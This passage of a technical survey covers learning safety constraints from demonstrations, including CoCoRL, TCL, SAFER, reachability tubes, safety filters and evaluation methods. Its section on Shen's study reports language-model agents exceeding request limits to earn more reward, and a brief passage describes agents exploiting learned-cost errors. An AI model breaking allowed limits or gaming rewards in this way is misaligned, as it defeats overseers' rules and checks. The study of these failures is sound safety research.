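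Each of the 400 must also be optimal and lie exactly on the boundary, so the constraint must reduce the reward the expert can earn. A driver who would never want to exceed the speed limit gives no information about where the limit is. Kim and colleagues conclude that exact recovery is "a red herring" for realistic problems, because an agent needs a correct cost only in the states that pursuing its rewards might lead it to.

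The more modest goal is to be safe on average over new tasks. Suppose the training tasks and the new tasks are random draws from the same distribution. With enough training tasks, the theorem bounds the agent's average excess cost over the experts by $(\bar\epsilon+3\epsilon)T$ and its average loss of reward by $2\epsilon T$, where $T$ is the length of a run. The term $\bar\epsilon$ shrinks with more rounds of the algorithm, and $\epsilon$ shrinks with more training tasks.

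Part of the proof requires the learner to estimate, for each of $N$ candidate cost functions, the share of tasks in which the expert obeys it. To get every estimate within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$K\ge\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

tasks. For 1,000 candidates, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 530 tasks. Ten times as many candidates would add only about 115 more, but cutting the error to 0.01 would multiply the number by 100. The full theorem needs more tasks still, and the number rises with the square of the length of a run.

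These are worst-case figures, and far fewer tasks may be enough in practice. But the guarantee covers only the average across tasks. If one task in a hundred requires reaching across a hot stove, an agent can burn itself every time it does that task and still have a good average.

### Ten goals in a maze

The multi-task experiment used Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, in a maze. Ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal on the right side of the maze and two starting points on the left. A planner chose a path across a ten-by-ten grid, and a low-level controller moved the robot from cell to cell. The learner had access to the goals but not to the locations of the walls.

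The network trained on data for a single goal learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues also trained a separate network for each goal and combined their outputs, but this failed whether they took the average or the maximum, probably because each network rates the other experts' routes as likely to be unsafe. If a corridor leads to only one goal, nine networks could rate it as unsafe and only one as safe.

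A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze. The robot matched the experts' reward and cost after one round, and the learned walls became more accurate in later rounds. The robot never entered the real maze during this training.

The maze experiment clearly shows that pooled data lead to a better constraint than data from one task. However, the pooled constraint was evaluated only on the ten goals used to learn it, so the experiment does not show whether it works on a new task. Only the single-task network, which failed, was tested on unfamiliar goals.

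Kim and colleagues also compared the single-task version of their method with the earlier method of Chou and colleagues, on a robot that had to stay on one side of a line. The earlier method's hit-and-run sampling was impractical for runs of over 1,000 steps, so Kim and colleagues replaced it with a trained policy. This modified version placed the line wrongly, and its cost was about 2,000 higher than the expert's. After ten rounds, Kim and colleagues' own method found the line almost exactly and was slightly safer than the expert. Because of the modification, the comparison shows the value of repeating the search after each new constraint but is weak evidence about the original method.

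### Treating mixtures of safe behaviour as safe

CoCoRL (Lindner et al.) also uses safe demonstrations of several tasks, but their rewards are unknown. CoCoRL describes each expert policy by the average discounted total of each feature, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. Mixtures of safe policies are also safe, so CoCoRL takes the convex hull of the demonstrations (the set of all their weighted averages) as the safe set.

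Suppose two features describe a policy for driving: the share of time spent at high speed and the share spent close to the car in front. One safe driver scores $(0.2,0.6)$ and another scores $(0.6,0.2)$. Their mixtures are the points

$$w\,(0.2,0.6)+(1-w)\,(0.6,0.2),\qquad 0\le w\le1,$$

which form a straight line between the two drivers. An even mixture gives $(0.4,0.4)$. A driver at $(0.3,0.3)$ goes fast less often and keeps a greater distance, but isn't on the line, so CoCoRL does not permit that behaviour. It cannot rule out a further constraint, such as a minimum speed, that such a driver would break.

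Lindner and colleagues prove that a learner with no other information has to be this cautious. For any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints and rewards would explain all the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe. Policies inside the hull are safe even if the experts aren't good at their tasks. If the learner has to estimate the experts' averages from a limited number of runs, the guarantee is only that, with high probability, a policy exceeds the budget by at most a small amount.

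The experts' skill matters for how useful the hull is. If each expert is optimal and new rewards come from the same distribution as the old ones, the hull eventually contains everything the agent needs. For a safe region with $N$ corners, the probability of losing any reward on a new task is at most $\delta$ after

$$k\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-\delta/N)}$$

demonstrations. With four corners and $\delta=0.1$, this is 146. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features, so a long feature list makes this bound much larger.

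### What an unsafe point adds

CoCoRL uses no unsafe demonstrations, but its geometry makes it easy to work out what one would add. Suppose a third driver's policy is known to be unsafe and has the averages $u=(0.7,0.7)$. That driver must exceed the budget for at least one constraint. Write this constraint as $\phi\cdot x\le b$, where $\phi$ holds the weights of the features. Then $\phi\cdot u>b$, while every safe point $s$ satisfies $\phi\cdot s\le b$. For any $t\ge0$,

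$$\phi\cdot\big(u+t(u-s)\big)=\phi\cdot u+t\,(\phi\cdot u-\phi\cdot s)>b .$$

So if a straight line runs from a safe point to the unsafe one, every point beyond the unsafe one on that line is also unsafe. The line from $(0.2,0.6)$ continues through $(0.95,0.75)$, and the line from $(0.6,0.2)$ continues through $(0.75,0.95)$. The lines from all mixtures of the two safe drivers fill in the wedge between these two lines.

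| Driver | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.4,0.4)$ | safe | an even mixture of the two safe drivers |
| $(0.9,0.9)$ | unsafe | on the line from $(0.4,0.4)$ through $u$ |
| $(0.55,0.55)$ | unknown | between a safe point and an unsafe one |
| $(0.9,0.7)$ | unknown | outside the wedge |
| $(0.3,0.3)$ | unknown | another constraint could forbid it |

The algorithm doesn't classify the driver at $(0.9,0.7)$ as unsafe, even though this driver goes fast more often than $u$ and is close to other cars just as often. This is because the algorithm doesn't assume that speed is dangerous. If we add the assumption that more of either feature can never be safer, it classifies this driver as unsafe too.

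If there is only one constraint, the unsafe point $u$ also enlarges the safe set, which gives the agent more freedom. Moving from $u$ to a safe point lowers the cost, and continuing in that direction lowers it further, so $(0.3,0.3)$ must be safe. No number of safe demonstrations on the line between the two drivers could enlarge the set this way.

The gap between $(0.4,0.4)$ and $(0.7,0.7)$ remains. A mild violation at $(0.5,0.5)$ would narrow it, but further crashes at $(0.9,0.9)$ would not. The point $u$ must describe an unsafe policy rather than a single run, because one bad run from a driver who is safe on average could be misleading.

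Lindner and colleagues derive a similar unsafe region without unsafe labels by assuming that every expert is optimal. Suppose the driver at $(0.6,0.2)$ would have earned less reward by driving like the one at $(0.2,0.6)$. If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, moving further from that point, to $(0.8,0)$, would have earned the driver more. An optimal driver would have done so if it were allowed, so $(0.8,0)$ must be forbidden.

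### Known rewards or replayed behaviour

The two groups object to each other's central assumption. Lindner and colleagues consider known rewards unrealistic, because drivers on the same road have different destinations and preferences that nobody has written down. Kim and colleagues reply that an agent restricted to mixtures of earlier behaviour only replays it and may do very badly on a new task.

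In gridworld experiments, Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with an idealised imitator that keeps all the demonstrated policies and picks the best one for each new reward. The two performed identically, even when the goals were new, which supports the criticism that CoCoRL only replays demonstrations. They match because, if the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, some corner of the hull is always at least as good as any other point in it, and every corner corresponds to a demonstrated policy.

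CoCoRL can do better than the demonstrations only if the features leave out some information. For example, if they record speed and distance to other cars but not direction, a car can go straight on at a junction while keeping the same speeds and distances as cars that turned. But the missing information must not matter for safety. If the features also leave out pedestrians, the constraint won't prevent the car from hitting them.

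In the driving experiment, a car that had learned only from demonstrations of turns had to go straight on. CoCoRL drove safely and earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations, and the imitator did much worse. Methods that learned a penalty usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars, and did so more often on the new task.

Some of CoCoRL's safety came from a default controller that took over when the optimiser couldn't find a policy inside the hull. It stopped the car before the junction and earned no reward. This is acceptable at a simulated junction, but a household robot that often fails to move is not much use.

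On this evidence, CoCoRL is the better choice if the rewards are unknown and a violation would be serious. The method from Kim and colleagues can permit more, because it forbids behavior only when there is evidence against it, but it depends on correct rewards and has only been tested on familiar goals. Unsafe labels would reduce both the dependence on known rewards and the need to treat everything unfamiliar as dangerous.

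*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, MOCI, which tries to learn the rewards and the constraint together from unlabelled runs by experts with different preferences. MOCI repeatedly estimates which group each run belongs to, updates each group's preferences, and then forbids unvisited cells one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry do. The user has to supply the features and the number of groups.

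MOCI was tested on demonstrations from experts crossing a small grid where water was forbidden. Ten runs came from experts who preferred grass and ten from experts who preferred rocks. On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, equivalent to less than one wrong cell. A maximum-likelihood method from McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), which needs a known reward, had an error of 0.25, or about six wrong cells. MOCI still forbade some harmless cells that neither group had entered.

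Separating the two groups contributed little to this result. When Shah and colleagues made MOCI treat all the experts as one group, its average error rose from 0.023 to 0.027, a small increase compared with the variation between trials. Most of the advantage apparently came from learning a reward at all, at least on a grid where two routes already cover much of the space.

### Splitting the reward into a task and a remainder

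*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* presents transferable constraint learning (TCL), which avoids the need for an exact reward in a different way. The user specifies only which features the task reward may depend on. For a robot carrying an object on a tray, these are the positions of the tray and the goal.

TCL first learns an overall reward that explains the demonstrations, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does. It then looks for the task reward, using only the permitted features, whose policy comes closest to the policy for the overall reward. Whatever is left over becomes the constraint:

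$$r(s,a)=r_{\text{task}}(s,a)+r_{\text{rest}}(s,a),\qquad c(s,a)=-r_{\text{rest}}(s,a).$$

Suppose the overall reward for an upright object is 10 at the goal and 6 elsewhere, and tilting the object lowers the reward by 6 in both places. A task reward that depends only on position can account for the 10 and the 6 but not for the effect of tilting, which leaves a cost of 6 for a tilted object. On a new task, the agent trains on that task's reward with this cost as a constraint. The limit is the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations.

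The tray task required the robot to keep the object within 15 degrees of upright. In simulation, TCL learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The evaluation covered 6,000 situations with three types of object. Half the situations had start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and half had random ones. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1 per cent of cases. The paper reports that TCL outperformed the next best method, ICRL, by up to 72 per cent, and that ICRL did much worse with unfamiliar objects.

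TCL also had the lowest violation rates in two other simulated tasks: following a curved wall at a fixed distance and wiping a curved surface with enough force. In another test, the constraint it learned was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints still reflected much of the task.

The team trained a policy on a real robot arm for six hours to produce 16 demonstrations with the bar. TCL then learned to carry a T-shaped object without tilting it far, though the paper gives no success rate for this test.

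These results show that the constraint can transfer to new objects, positions and surfaces. But the tasks themselves did not change, since the robot always had to carry something to a goal, follow a wall or wipe a surface. The demonstrations for each constraint also came from a single task, so TCL relies on the choice of features where Kim and colleagues rely on several tasks.

That choice is made by hand, as Liu and colleagues point out, and errors in it can add a false constraint or miss a real one. If the expert carried the tray slowly out of habit, and speed is not a task feature, slowness may become part of the constraint. If the tray must stay away from the edge of a table, and position is a task feature, this rule may become part of the task reward, and the agent would lose it when the task changes. TCL is also sensitive to mistakes in the demonstrations, because one clumsy step raises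 the limit for every later task.

### Reusable skills from safe and unsafe data

*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) uses both safe and unsafe examples from many tasks. It learns skills, which are reusable ways of producing sensible actions, rather than a separate constraint. An agent with a new task then learns which skills to use, which is easier than learning every movement from scratch.

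The skills come from a normalising flow, a neural network that can run in both directions. It turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an action that suits the current state. The model assigns high probability to actions produced from values of $z$ near zero and low probability to those produced from values far from zero. For a new task, the agent learns to choose $z$ instead of choosing the action directly.

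An earlier method, PARROT, trains the same kind of network only on safe and successful runs. This seems cautious, but networks like this are unreliable on examples unlike their training data. When Slack and colleagues tested PARROT on recorded unsafe actions, it rated many of them as likely. SAFER therefore also trains on the unsafe actions and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log p(a_{\text{safe}}\mid s,v)-\beta\log p(a_{\text{unsafe}}\mid s,v)\big]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(v\mid\text{recent states})\,\|\,p(v)\big).$$

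The first term makes safe actions more likely and the second makes unsafe ones less likely. The variable $v$ summarises what recent camera images show about safety, such as the position of an obstacle that the arm now hides. The last term keeps $v$ close to a standard distribution. The penalty on unsafe actions has no limit, because their probability can always get closer to zero. Slack and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ no higher than 0.0001 and froze the second term if training became unstable.

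After training, SAFER restricts $z$ to a range around zero, set so that at most a chosen share of the recorded actions inside it are unsafe. Slack and colleagues prove that some range contains only safe actions if every state has a safe action and the model always rates safe actions as more likely than unsafe ones. A real model will not separate safe and unsafe actions perfectly, and Slack and colleagues allowed an unsafe share of up to 15 per cent in their main experiments.

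Slack and colleagues drew on the board game Operation for their tests. In the game, players remove small objects without touching the sides of the holes. In the tests, a simulated arm had to lift an object out of a container, and each contact between the arm and the container counted as a violation. There were 40 tasks with different objects and containers. A scripted controller with added noise produced at least a million steps. Each step had one label for whether it was safe and another for whether it belonged to a successful run.

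They evaluated SAFER on six of the harder tasks. On each, the agent trained for 50,000 steps with a reward for removing the object but no signal for violations. The table gives the success rate, then the number of violations during training. "No unsafe data" is SAFER trained without the term for unsafe actions, and SAC learns without any skills.

| Task | SAFER | PARROT | No unsafe data | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
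| 1 | 21%; 610 | 0%; 6,332 | 5%; 5,929 | 0%; 2,045 |
| 2 | 87%; 51 | 13%; 307 | 24%; 1,576 | 0%; 876 |
| 3 | 89%; 10 | 26%; 13 | 27%; 1,039 | 0%; 1,055 |
| 4 | 28%; 455 | 16%; 541 | 1%; 5,056 | 0%; 2,736 |
| 5 | 54%; 1,707 | 34%; 2,414 | 7%; 2,796 | 0%; 2,188 |
| 6 | 83%; 7 | 6%; 932 | 12%; 2,085 | 2%; 756 |

SAFER had the highest success rate and the fewest violations on every task. On tasks 3 and 4, the difference in violations between SAFER and PARROT was small compared with the variation between runs. On task 5, SAFER still touched the container on 3.4 per cent of steps.

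Neither the variable $v$ nor the unsafe data helped alone. Without the unsafe data, violations on task 6 rose from 7 to 2,085, and there were more violations than with PARROT on five of the six tasks. When Slack and colleagues removed $v$ and kept the unsafe data, the success rate on tasks 2 and 5 never exceeded 10 per cent. Apparently the same movement can be safe or unsafe depending on things that a single image doesn't show.

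On task 5, a permitted range with about 15 per cent unsafe actions gave the best balance between safety and task performance. A narrower range reduced violations, but the arm could no longer explore enough to solve the task.

SAFER comes closest of these methods to learning safety from both safe and unsafe examples and transferring it to other tasks, but the evidence has gaps. The paper describes the six evaluation tasks as part of the 40-task set that supplied the training data, and does not clearly state that it excluded them from training. All 40 tasks also share the same goal and rule. The object and container change, so the arm must recognise danger with different shapes, but it never has to follow the rule while pursuing a different goal.

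The method also requires far more than a few demonstrations. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that a labelled dataset of this size may be impractical to collect, and that SAFER may not learn useful constraints without unsafe examples. A person labelling a million steps at 0.8 seconds each would need about 220 hours.

Because SAFER learns skills, its rule cannot be extracted and applied to an agent that moves differently. One advantage is that SAFER can in principle pick up safety-relevant differences between objects from recent images, while a single shared constraint has to include them. For example, Slack and colleagues point out that a household robot can safely drop a sponge but not a cast-iron pot.

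### Few successors use both labels

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 combine safe and unsafe labels with several tasks. The one most similar to SAFER is *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025). Its method learns skills from earlier demonstrations and trains a separate model to predict how risky each skill is in a given state. The risk model uses positive-unlabelled learning, so it needs labels for only one class. During a new task, the agent uses these predictions to plan ahead and choose less risky skills.

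*DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns spoken or written instructions into robot movements, fits one constraint to demonstrations of several tasks. All the real demonstrations are safe. The system simulates unsafe runs and fits the constraint to both the demonstrations and the simulated runs, much as Chou and colleagues do, but for all the tasks at once. It therefore infers the unsafe labels from a known objective.

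Other recent methods do not use unsafe labels. MOCI uses only safe runs. CF-KKT, from Zhang and colleagues, uses a learned model to generate its own violations and works on one task at a time.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* tests transfer between two tasks, using features learned from a cost signal. Reusing the old policy and the frozen features made learning on the new task much more efficient than reusing the policy alone, and adjusting the features to the new task helped further. These features come from an agent's own experience of failure, as do the safety critics from Srinivasan and colleagues, so the results do not show how well features learned from a handful of labelled demonstrations would transfer.

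## When a learned constraint stops holding

Suppose a car learns to avoid a wall from recordings of careful drivers. The drivers never hit the wall, and they never headed for it at full speed from a few metres away, because braking could not have prevented a crash. The recordings contain neither kind of state, so the learner cannot tell a collision from a state in which a collision is unavoidable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning marks both as unsafe. Whether a collision is unavoidable depends on the car's brakes, so the learned constraint may not transfer to a car with different brakes, even if the wall is in the same place.

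### States from which nothing helps

The failure set $\mathcal F$ contains the states that are themselves failures, such as touching the wall. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding failure:

$$\text{BRT}(\mathcal F)=\{s:\ \text{for every policy, some disturbance drives the agent from } s \text{ into } \mathcal F\}.$$

A disturbance is anything the agent does not control, such as wind.

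The proof starts with two experts who have the same reward. One must stay out of the failure set $\mathcal F$, and the other must stay out of the whole tube, which contains $\mathcal F$. Their best policies are identical because entering the tube always leads to failure, so both experts must avoid it. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot show which of the two rules the expert obeyed.

The second step works out what one round of learning recovers. The learner begins with no constraint and earns a bonus for acting randomly, so it visits every state with some probability. The expert earns the same bonus within the constraint, so it visits every state outside the tube and none inside. If $\rho(s)$ is how often each of them visits a state, the best classifier for telling their states apart gives

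$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

The cost is infinite inside the tube, where the denominator is zero, and finite everywhere else, so the forbidden region is exactly the tube.

Even across many tasks, real experts never visit some safe states, so in practice the learned region is roughly the tube plus those states.

The researchers tested the result on a simulated car that steers around a circular obstacle while wind pushes it. An agile version could reverse away from the obstacle at up to 0.9 units per second, slightly faster than the strongest wind, while a sluggish version could reverse at only 0.1. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each version, with varied starts and goals, and applied the multi-task algorithm from Kim and colleagues. They also calculated the true tubes from the known obstacle.

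The sluggish car's tube was larger than the agile car's, and so was the constraint learned from its demonstrations. The evidence that the learned constraints match the tubes is mainly visual, and the constraints had errors where the experts seldom went. For the agile car, the learned region was close to the obstacle itself, and the paper suggests that earlier work overlooked the tube because it commonly used agile robots. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* reports a similar pattern on a simulated pendulum, where the learned constraint marked the failure states and most of the states that lead to them.

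### Two cars and a wall

A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres, and one with brakes half as strong needs 20. A constraint learned from careful drivers of the first car would forbid travelling at 10 m/s less than 10 metres from a wall. For the second car, the boundary would have to be at 20 metres.

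Suppose an engineer uses each boundary as a last-moment check, which lets the car drive freely and brakes fully when it reaches the boundary.

| Boundary learned from | Car with strong brakes | Car with weak brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Car with strong brakes (10 m) | stops at the wall | hits the wall at 7 m/s |
| Car with weak brakes (20 m) | stops 10 m short | stops at the wall |

The weak car crashes because the check lets it reach a state where its own brakes can't stop it in time. It would be safe if it had trained under the borrowed constraint and could plan ahead. It would then learn to start braking at 20 metres, because waiting until 10 metres would take it into the forbidden region.

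The paper's definitions imply that an agent in this position will not be too cautious, although the paper argues that it will be. If a car with strong brakes cannot avoid failure from some state, a car with weak brakes cannot either, so any state that forces the weak car into the borrowed region is one from which it was already bound to fail. This holds whenever the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can.

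Planning does not help when the strong car borrows the weak car's constraint. The strong car must slow down as early as the weak one, so it takes 4 seconds instead of 3 to cover the last 20 metres. If it comes out of a side road 15 metres from a barrier at 10 m/s, it could stop with 5 metres to spare, but the borrowed constraint forbids that combination of position and speed.

Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy can satisfy its constraints in training and break them in a real environment that behaves differently. This can happen even when the constraints are correct. For example, a policy that learned to brake at 10 metres in a simulator will still do so in a car with worn brakes, and the car may stop too late.

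As one remedy, the tube paper proposes learning a constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid. With the two cars, this gives the strong car's boundary, so the weak car's data add nothing. The overlap gets closer to the true failure set if the systems have different strengths, such as when one brakes well and another swerves well.

Work on learning rewards supports collecting demonstrations from varied systems. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose which dynamics the expert should demonstrate next to reduce uncertainty about the reward. This considerably reduced the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward that transfers. Transfer is harder when the goal changes too, and *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) describes it as unreliable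 for unseen combinations of dynamics and goals.

The tube paper also suggests learning from features that do not depend on the dynamics. A rule about the distance left after full braking would work for both cars, but calculating that distance requires knowing how well each car brakes.

### What unsafe demonstrations change

A recording that ends in a collision contains a state inside the failure set, a kind of state missing from recordings of careful driving. If someone labels that state, the learner can identify the failure and then compute the tube separately for each car.

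Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, take this approach with camera images. They train a classifier on single observations labelled safe or failed, which gives a function $\ell(s)$ that is negative in the failure set. They then calculate

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The value $V(s)$ is the lowest $\ell$ the robot will meet if it does its best to avoid failure, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable.

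Let $\ell$ be the distance to the wall, negative beyond it. For a car 15 metres away at 10 m/s, $V$ is $15-10=5$ with strong brakes and $15-20=-5$ with weak ones. Both cars have the same failure set and differ only in their predicted next states.

Nakamura and colleagues predict those states with a world model. In their experiments, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. The safety controller reduced failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy that imitated demonstrations. On a real robot arm, the filter corrected movements that would have spilled sweets from an open bag, including with unfamiliar bag colours and backgrounds. An engineer could reuse the labelled images for a robot that moves differently, but would need a world model that predicts the new robot's movements.

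A label on the whole run is much less informative. In every recording of a crash, the car covers the last few metres at speed before hitting the wall, and no safe recording includes either the fast approach or the impact. As with the two suspect cells, the labels fit two rules equally well, one against touching the wall and one against being 5 metres away at 10 m/s. The learner can therefore end up with the tube of the car that crashed, even with unsafe examples. A safe recording from a car that can stop within 5 metres would distinguish the two rules.

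Zhang and colleagues' artificially generated violations have the same limitation. Their maze test cannot show whether the method learned the obstacles or the tube, because they scored the learned map only at zero speed. A stationary robot next to an obstacle can stay where it is, so the two regions are the same at that speed.

### Changing the robot or the task

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, tested transfer across both robots and tasks. A one-class decision tree learns from a single kind of example, here the steps of safe experts. It splits one feature at a time into intervals, based on how the experts' values for that feature are distributed. The resulting boxes contain the experts' steps, and any step outside them breaks a readable rule, such as "speed above 1.46".

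Baert and colleagues then discard rules that an agent rarely breaks during training. They reason that if pursuing reward does not lead the agent to break a rule, the expert probably did not need that rule.

The experiments used two simulated robots, Point and the two-wheeled Car. The robot has to reach a location in the Goal task and push a box to a location in the Push task, while avoiding hazards in both. The features were speed, acceleration and 16 sensor readings of how close the hazards were. Each cell of the table gives the average reward, then the average true cost.

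| Rules learned from | Point, Goal | Car, Goal | Point, Push | Car, Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9; 27.9 | 4.9; 35.1 | 0.6; 54.5 | 0.7; 47.4 |
| Car, Goal | 12.2; 41.0 | 15.1; 33.7 | 0.9; 50.3 | 0.7; 48.7 |
| Point, Push | 0.5; 4.5 | 0.1; 6.5 | 0.6; 26.2 | 0.4; 18.7 |
| Car, Push | 0.1; 13.9 | 0.3; 14.4 | 0.5; 25.7 | 0.5; 24.6 |

Transfer worked best between robots doing the same task, but it was uneven. The Point robot kept most of its reward with the Car robot's goal-reaching rules, although its cost rose by almost half. The Car robot lost two thirds of its reward with the Point robot's rules.

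Changing the task hurt performance more. Robots that followed rules learned from pushing while trying to reach a goal had low costs but earned almost no reward. Robots that pushed objects under rules learned from goal-reaching incurred about twice the cost they had under the pushing rules.

Baert and colleagues found that the pushing demonstrations produced stricter rules, probably because the pushing experts were poor at their task, since even agents trained with the true constraint struggled to learn it. Experts who get little done show only a narrow range of behaviour, and the tree classifies everything outside that range as unsafe. Deeper trees draw tighter boxes, which usually reduces constraint violations but makes this problem worse.

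### Rules about the wrong feature

Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of drivers on German motorways. One rule in effect forbids staying in the right-hand lane when the left lane is clear for more than about 325 metres behind and 345 metres ahead. An empty left lane does not make the right lane dangerous, so the rule probably reflects where these drivers happened to be. An agent that obeys it will tend to move left even when safety doesn't require it. Baert and colleagues could spot the mistake because the rule was readable, but the same mistake in a neural cost function might go unnoticed until the agent drove on a different road.

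Examples of failure do not rule out this kind of error. In an experiment from *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. In the training data, each movement occurred more often with a particular background colour, and the robot learned to rely on the colour. An earlier method, Demo-SCORE, trained classifiers to separate failed from successful states and wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book. The cause was the white background, which was more common with horizontal pulls. *CUPID* traced the failures to the demonstrations that had caused them and rebalanced the data, after which the robot succeeded in 84 per cent of runs.

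Combining data from several people can also create misleading patterns. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) explains that when all the experts' recordings carry the same label, the personal preferences of whoever supplied the most data can be mistaken for part of what makes behaviour good. A learned reward that includes those preferences can fail when the dynamics change.

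### Unfamiliar states and missing hazards

A constraint learned only from safe demonstrations tends to be too strict in states the demonstrations don't cover. Methods that rely on a learned world model can instead be too lenient. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that the model's prediction errors can grow in unfamiliar conditions and carry over into the safety value, so the robot may proceed with confidence when it should not.

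The danger is greater when the old data lack a whole type of hazard. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid two regions, with no recording of it entering one of them. When the world model predicted a path into that region, it showed the car suddenly jumping to a safe place. A filter built on such predictions does not detect the danger, so it gives no warning before the failure.

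To address this, they train several networks to predict the next state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure, so the filter steers the robot away from anything the networks cannot predict reliably. The robot may also avoid new situations that are harmless. They tested this in simulation and on a real robot arm that a person controlled to play the block-stacking game Jenga, where the data lacks most of the ways the tower can fall. *When World Models Lie* warns that such uncertainty signals can miss prediction errors. Its own filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes and becomes more cautious when the two differ.

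An optimiser makes these errors worse because it selects for them. Suppose a robot is in a state where all ten of its actions lead to failure, and the model has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly predicting that each one is safe. If the errors are independent, at least one action looks safe with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. The safety value depends on the best-looking action, so the filter would usually classify this state as safe.

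An agent can also find such errors through practice, as the Road Runner agent did. Typically, the learned cost falls during training while true violations rise, so anyone who measures only the learned cost will miss the problem.

### Transfer in language-model agents

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied how far safety training carries over in agents built on a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. In one set of tasks, the agent may make only a limited number of requests to an outside service. If it exceeds the limit, it can do more real work and earn more reward than it could within the rules.

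A program labels each finished run by whether it broke a rule, and training subtracts 1 from the reward if it did. Much as in RLSF, each label covers a whole run of the agent's own behaviour. But the check is written by hand and the instructions state the rules, so the agent learns to obey rules rather than discover them.

The table shows how often agents broke a rule in a way that earned more than any permitted run could.

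| Change from training | Starting model | Trained on reward alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New allowances and wording | 3% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Separate limit for each account | 16% | 78% | 3% |
| From certifying software repairs to allocating resources | 32% | 45% | 27% |

The training still worked well when Shen reworded the permission or changed its scope. When the allowance was larger, the agent used the extra requests in 94 of 96 runs, so it was not just refusing to use the service.

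The penalty gave much weaker protection when the kind of task changed. In the last row, it mostly prevented the harm caused by training on reward alone. Counting all violations, including those that earned no reward, the agent trained with the penalty broke a rule in 39 of 62 runs, the same number as the starting model.

Agents trained on resource limits did better on tasks where reports and approvals could become outdated partway through. Those trained with the penalty completed 57 of 64 runs without a violation, compared with 34 for those trained on reward alone and 43 for the starting model. When Shen combined these requirements with permissions that also changed during the task, the counts were 36, 29 and 27, respectively.

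## Testing a learned constraint

Suppose a household robot has learned a constraint against breaking plates from labelled recordings of sandwich-making. The easiest way to test the constraint is on labelled recordings the learner has not seen. The tester adds up the learned cost of each run, flags the run if the total exceeds a threshold, and counts the unsafe runs that were missed and the safe runs that were flagged. The threshold has to come from other data, because one chosen on the test runs will overfit them. The tester should also hold out whole runs rather than single steps, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and a learner that has seen step 500 has in effect seen step 501.

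Held-out runs can share a flaw with the training runs. A constraint based on darkness rather than danger, as in the night-shift example, would score perfectly on more recordings from the same shifts, so the held-out set should include safe night drives and unsafe daytime ones. It should also include runs with mid-range costs, which are the hardest to classify.

A constraint that scores well on recordings can still produce an unsafe agent, because training steers the agent towards states where the learned cost is wrongly low. The next step is to train an agent under the constraint and compare its true cost with that of an agent trained without a constraint and one trained with the true constraint. All three should use the same learning algorithm. Papadopoulos and Vouros found that VICRL had a higher average cost than unconstrained SAC on Point-Goal1, but this doesn't show that the inferred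 constraint made the agent less safe, because VICRL trains its agent with PPO rather than SAC. PPO without a constraint had a cost of 57.2, compared with 63.0 for VICRL, and that difference is smaller than the variation between VICRL's training runs.

The tester checks whether the constraint transfers by training new agents on a task absent from the demonstrations, such as clearing the table, and measuring violations of the true constraint and lost reward. Lost reward is how much less the agent earns with the learned constraint than with the true one. The results table gives invented numbers for two learned constraints, with 100 test runs per agent.

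| Constraint during training | Runs with a broken plate | Average reward | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100 | – |
| True constraint | 1 | 80 | 0 |
| Learned constraint A | 2 | 30 | 50 |
| Learned constraint B | 35 | 95 | −15 |

Constraint A protects the plates, but the robot loses most of its reward, perhaps because the constraint forbids reaching across the table at all. Constraint B hardly changes the robot's behaviour, so it has not transferred. The comparison works only because the unconstrained robot often breaks plates. If it broke only one plate in 100 runs, a useless constraint would look as safe as a good one.

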